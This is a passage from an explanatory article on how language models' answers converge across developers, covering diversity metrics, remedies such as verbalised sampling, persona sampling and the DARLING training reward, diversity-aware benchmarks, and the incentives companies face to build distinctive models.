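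Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different collections of text too costly to be realistic, but Levine and colleagues have since done it with talkie and its twin. Other suitable models exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on text from before 1913, and a way to fine-tune it on answers that use only words from historical documents. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a study of historical Polish text, lists two series of English models with modern cutoffs, TiMaGPT (one model for each year from 2011 to 2022) and ChronoGPT (one for each year from 1999 to 2024). The TiMaGPT models are only as large as the smallest GPT-2, so they may be too weak to become useful assistants.

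The ChronoGPT series could provide an easy first test, even without fine-tuning. A researcher could ask the 2021 and 2024 models to complete the same metaphors and to name a tree, a tool and a random word. People's favourite trees and metaphors probably changed little in those three years, so if the 2024 model gave the answers AI assistants usually give much more often than the 2021 model did, that would suggest it had learned them from generated text.

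## What can keep models different, and at what cost?

Some likeness between models is useful, such as when every assistant gives the same correct dose for a medicine and refuses to help build a bomb. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* treats a narrow range of programs as an advantage when it means that models write efficient code more often, but a narrow range of opinions as a loss. Likeness does harm when the common choice is arbitrary or wrong. If thousands of founders ask for a company name and get the same few suggestions, most of them will have to find another name, and if two models make the same error, one can't be used to correct the other.

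For some requests, people may want each assistant to be consistent and different assistants to disagree. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) discusses which car was the best to buy in 2023. GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota in all five answers printed in the paper, while eight people named eight different cars. One person would probably repeat the same advice, so naming a random car each time would not make GPT-4o a better adviser. Several assistants with different, well-founded favourites would be more like the group of people.

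### Counting only good answers

A measure of variety has to take quality into account, because a model that outputs random characters almost never repeats itself. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measure "effective semantic diversity", the variety among answers that are good enough to use. In its simplest form, this is

number of different acceptable answers / number of answers

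The study used 108 programming tasks that specified the input, such as lists of four numbers, but left open what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was acceptable if it ran on every test input and returned a result. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results on all the inputs.

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 work and all 8 are different. Its score is 25%. If a post-trained model also writes 32, and 30 work but only 15 of those are different, its score is 47%. The second model repeats itself more but provides more usable choices. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in Llama models. Versions trained with preference optimisation or reinforcement learning had more effective diversity than base or fine-tuned versions, although their working programs repeated one another more often. The main score for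 programs counts a working program and a broken one as different, which favours models that sometimes fail. The scoring for stories avoided this bias and gave the same ranking.

The same count could show how much variety comes from differences between models. A researcher would collect ten answers from one model and one answer from each of ten models, then count the different acceptable answers in each set. If the first set had three and the second had seven, asking other models would produce more variety than asking the same one again. When a question has only one acceptable answer, agreement between models does not reduce the number of acceptable answers. There is some evidence that switching models increases variety. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), the average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models.

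### Asking for several answers

The easiest remedies change only the prompt. In verbalised sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a response to typicality bias, the user asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below 10%. The method assumes that a post-trained model gives the most typical response to any request, so a request for one joke would produce the most typical joke. When the user requests several jokes with probabilities, the most typical response should be a range of jokes close to the one the model learned in pretraining.

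In tests with poems, stories and jokes, verbalised sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly. For a Tülu 3 model's poems, direct requests kept 24% of the base model's variety after preference optimisation, and verbalised sampling kept 67%. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
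|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also finds little benefit in adding probabilities. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the possible answers if asked to list them all and 87.2% if also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

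Zhang and colleagues found that the basic method lowered the quality of creative writing, though by less in larger models. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, almost all answers remained correct.

Verbalised sampling could leave different companies' models as alike as before, because it brings each model closer to what it learned in pretraining. When asked for US states, Claude Sonnet 4 gave probabilities close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining collection. If every assistant did the same, each would name many states, but all would favour the same ones. Two users would get the same state less often, but a user who wanted more variety would gain little by switching assistants. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly found that rewording requests increased the variety of each model's answers more than it increased the differences between the models'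 typical answers.

The new answers may also differ only on the surface. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) had six models write mathematics problems and comments on student essays, and compared the acceptable ones with teaching material written by people. Verbalised sampling and a prompt asking for 20 deliberately different responses reduced embedding similarity by an average of 28% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the outputs were still 27% more similar to one another than the human material was.

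The two diversity prompts changed the kinds of mathematics problem less than the wording. About 49% of the human problems asked students to calculate something, compared with 81% of the models' problems under direct prompting and 64% under the diversity prompts. Problems that asked students to analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations each made up less than 1% of the models' problems under direct prompting, and the diversity prompts hardly changed this. Much of the added variety came from new names and numbers. The human problems came from one published curriculum, whose writers could plan a mix of tasks, so separate teachers might have produced a narrower range.

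Users can also keep asking for a different answer in the same conversation, though this takes more work. NoveltyBench found that doing so made the answers of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro about as varied as those of eight people, while telling the models to be original helped only slightly. But this helps only users who know they want another answer.

### Personas and free lists

Few studies test whether a remedy reduces the similarity between models. *Beyond the Hivemind* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tests one on five models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Each model invents a persona, then answers in that role. At every token, the method discards unlikely candidates, then flattens the probabilities of the rest by raising them to the power 1/T and rescaling them. When T is 4, a token that was 16 times as likely as another becomes twice as likely, because the fourth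 root of 16 is 2.

Average similarity fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 between answers from the same model, and from above 0.7 to well below 0.6 between answers from different models. But a fall of 0.20 within every model would by itself lower the similarity between models by the same amount, so the method may have widened each model's range without moving the models apart. An AI judge rated the answers' coherence at about 7 out of 10 at the highest temperatures and above 7.5 when T was 4. Inventing a persona roughly doubles the wait before an answer begins. Only someone who controls how the model picks its tokens can use the full method.

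Giving every model the same persona can make models more alike. In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) gave five personas to nine models from different developers, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two models with the same persona agreed more than models without personas on 82 of Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests. For the 13 requests with the widest range of answers, the average overlap between models' ranked lists rose from 0.031 to 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. A method meant to keep models different can therefore make them more alike if every developer copies it in detail. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* similarly criticizes some existing methods for giving everyone who asks a similar question the same kind of "creativity".

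The main purpose of the CHOIR method is to find differences that a single answer hides. It borrows free listing from anthropology, where researchers ask people to name everything they can think of in a category. Wigler and Tsfasman repeatedly asked each model for its top 25 answers, using different wordings and temperatures, and grouped answers that expressed the same idea. An idea's salience is

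S = (1/N) Σ (L − R + 1)/L

where *N* is the number of lists, *L* is the length of a list and *R* is the idea's position in it. Lists without the idea add nothing to the sum. An idea that comes first in half of the lists and never appears in the others has a salience of 0.5. One that comes last in every list of 25 has a salience of 0.04.

The models agreed more than chance would predict on 93 of the 100 requests. Yet when a simple classifier was given the ideas in a persona's lists, it correctly identified which of the nine models had written them 87.7% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. So even when models' first answers agree, their ideas differ further down their lists. When a prompt told the models to go beyond their first instincts, more than half of the ideas they produced were new for 65 requests.

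Free lists only reveal existing differences, so they help only people who ask several models for long lists. The extra ideas may not be very useful either. In a small test, 25 people chose ideas from the persona lists about as often as they would have by chance. Wigler and Tsfasman conclude that using several providers does not guarantee several ways of thinking, and they advise people who combine models to check which ideas each one adds.

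### Rewarding variety in training

Developers can also reward varied answers during reinforcement learning. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called DARLING. The model writes eight answers to each request, and a classifier groups them by meaning. DARLING then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other seven that differ from it in meaning.

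For example, suppose that five of eight jokes use the same pun and the other three are all different. Each of the five differs from three of the other seven jokes, so a quality score of 0.8 is multiplied by 3/7 and falls to about 0.34. Each of the three different jokes keeps its full score, so one that scored 0.6 stays at 0.6. Training then makes the less common joke more likely.

The table compares DARLING with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards quality alone. The first column of results comes from NoveltyBench.

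| Model and training | Different answers out of ten | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Before the training, the larger model named Amazon all four times it was asked for a shop that sells leather wallets. Afterwards, its four answers were Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again.

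Greater variety did not reduce quality here, and may even have improved it. This kind of training makes an answer more likely only if it scores above the average of its batch, so a model learns little from eight near-identical answers. DARLING also improved results in competition mathematics. *PRISM* (2026) uses the same reasoning to keep several correct approaches available while a model learns mathematics and programming. However, the variety scores probably overstate DARLING's variety, because its classifier was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's. The quality scores come from AI judges, whose preferences may differ from people's.

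DARLING compares a model's answers only with one another. Two companies that used the same classifier and the same quality score could both train their models to choose evenly among the same five shops. The models' answers would then match 20% of the time instead of always, but neither model would suggest a shop the other would not. To make the models differ, a company would have to reward good answers that its competitors' models rarely give. Parikh's surprisal score could serve as this reward, but only for open requests, since it would otherwise penalise correct answers for being common. No leading commercial assistant is publicly known to have been trained with either kind of reward.

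### Changing the training text

Developers can replace some model-written training text with text written by people. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on about half of their human-written problems and comments. Embedding similarity fell by about 21% on average, but only 75% of the models' comments on essays were still accurate and relevant, and 96% of the mathematics problems were still calculation or construction tasks. The models also overused some of the teachers' habits, with questions in 41.5% of their comments, compared with 27% of the comments they were trained on. A larger collection of human text might work better, but from this one the models learned the teachers' phrases more readily than the judgement behind them.

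Another approach is to make generated text more varied. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions each, had Qwen3-32B solve them, and trained three small models on the results. The small models' average accuracy was 32.8% before training. Training on questions written one at a time lowered it to 30.6%, while training on questions written with verbalised sampling raised it to 36.1%. Developers therefore have a practical reason to want varied training text. But all three small models learned from Qwen3-32B's solutions, so the gain in accuracy does not show that they became less alike.

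Using more teachers or more human text would make models differ only if companies chose different ones, such as archives that their competitors do not have. Filtering out stock phrases would mainly affect the form of a model's writing. Sun and colleagues' classifier still identified most models after their text was paraphrased, so much of what distinguishes a teacher's writing would probably survive a filter.

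### Benchmarks that count different answers

Developers have little reason to preserve variety if benchmarks ignore it. NoveltyBench examined 67 papers that introduced benchmarks and found that over 90% of them assess only a single or best answer. Its own benchmark collects ten answers to each of 1,100 requests. It treats two answers as different if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot but new character names does not count as a new answer. The classifier that makes these decisions agreed with people on 79% of test pairs according to the paper's main text, but on 71% according to its appendix.

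The benchmark's utility score combines variety and quality:

U = [(1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ)] × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ nᵢ uᵢ

Here *k* is the number of answers, uᵢ is the quality of answer *i* from 1 to 10, and nᵢ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. *p* is the chance that a user asks for another answer, which the team set at 0.8. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores only 2.2, while one that gives two different perfect answers and then eight repeats scores 4.0.

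Among the twenty models in the original test, GPT-4o averaged 2.9 different answers out of ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8. The smallest Llama model averaged 6.7, but its utility score was only 2.8 because many of its answers were poor. These models are now old, but the results show why a benchmark needs to measure quality and variety together.

If developers selected models by this score, each model would probably offer more choices, but all the models could offer the same ones. To measure differences between models, a benchmark would have to score each model against the others, for example by counting the good answers it adds to those the others gave.

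Using a judge unrelated to a model's teacher can also help, because it is less likely to favour that model. But if companies all chose the same judge, they would still select for the same preferences. A panel of judges from different companies still needs some human checking. Tan and colleagues used judges from three companies, reviewed the 1,616 mathematics problems on which the judges disagreed, and overturned the majority's verdict on 26% of them.

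### Who gains from a distinctive model?

A developer benefits directly when its own model gives varied answers. The model learns more from reinforcement learning, writes more useful training text and gives users something new when they ask again. A developer gains less from making its model differ from competitors' models, because much of that benefit goes to people who use several assistants and to the wider public.

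The incentive also depends on how people choose. Suppose that 80% of users prefer one style and 20% prefer another, and that nine of ten companies offer the more popular style. If the tenth company offered the other style, it would win only about 20% of its comparisons on a site that ranks assistants by votes, and would come last. But if users picked the assistant they liked best, it would have 20% of the market, while the other nine would have about 9% each. If it copied the others, it could expect only 10%. A single ranking can therefore discourage a company from serving a minority, even when doing so would be profitable.

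Organisations that use several models have the clearest reason to choose ones that differ, even if this has drawbacks. Suppose a hospital has a model that is right on 90% of cases and wants a second one. Model X is right on 91% of cases, but on only a fifth of those that the first model gets wrong. Model Y is right on 90%, including three fifths of the first model's errors. A leaderboard would rank X higher, but at least one of the hospital's two models would be right on 96% of cases with Y, compared with 92% with X. The drawback is that the hospital would have more disagreements to settle with Y. In 6% of all cases, Y would be wrong and the first model right, compared with 1% for X.
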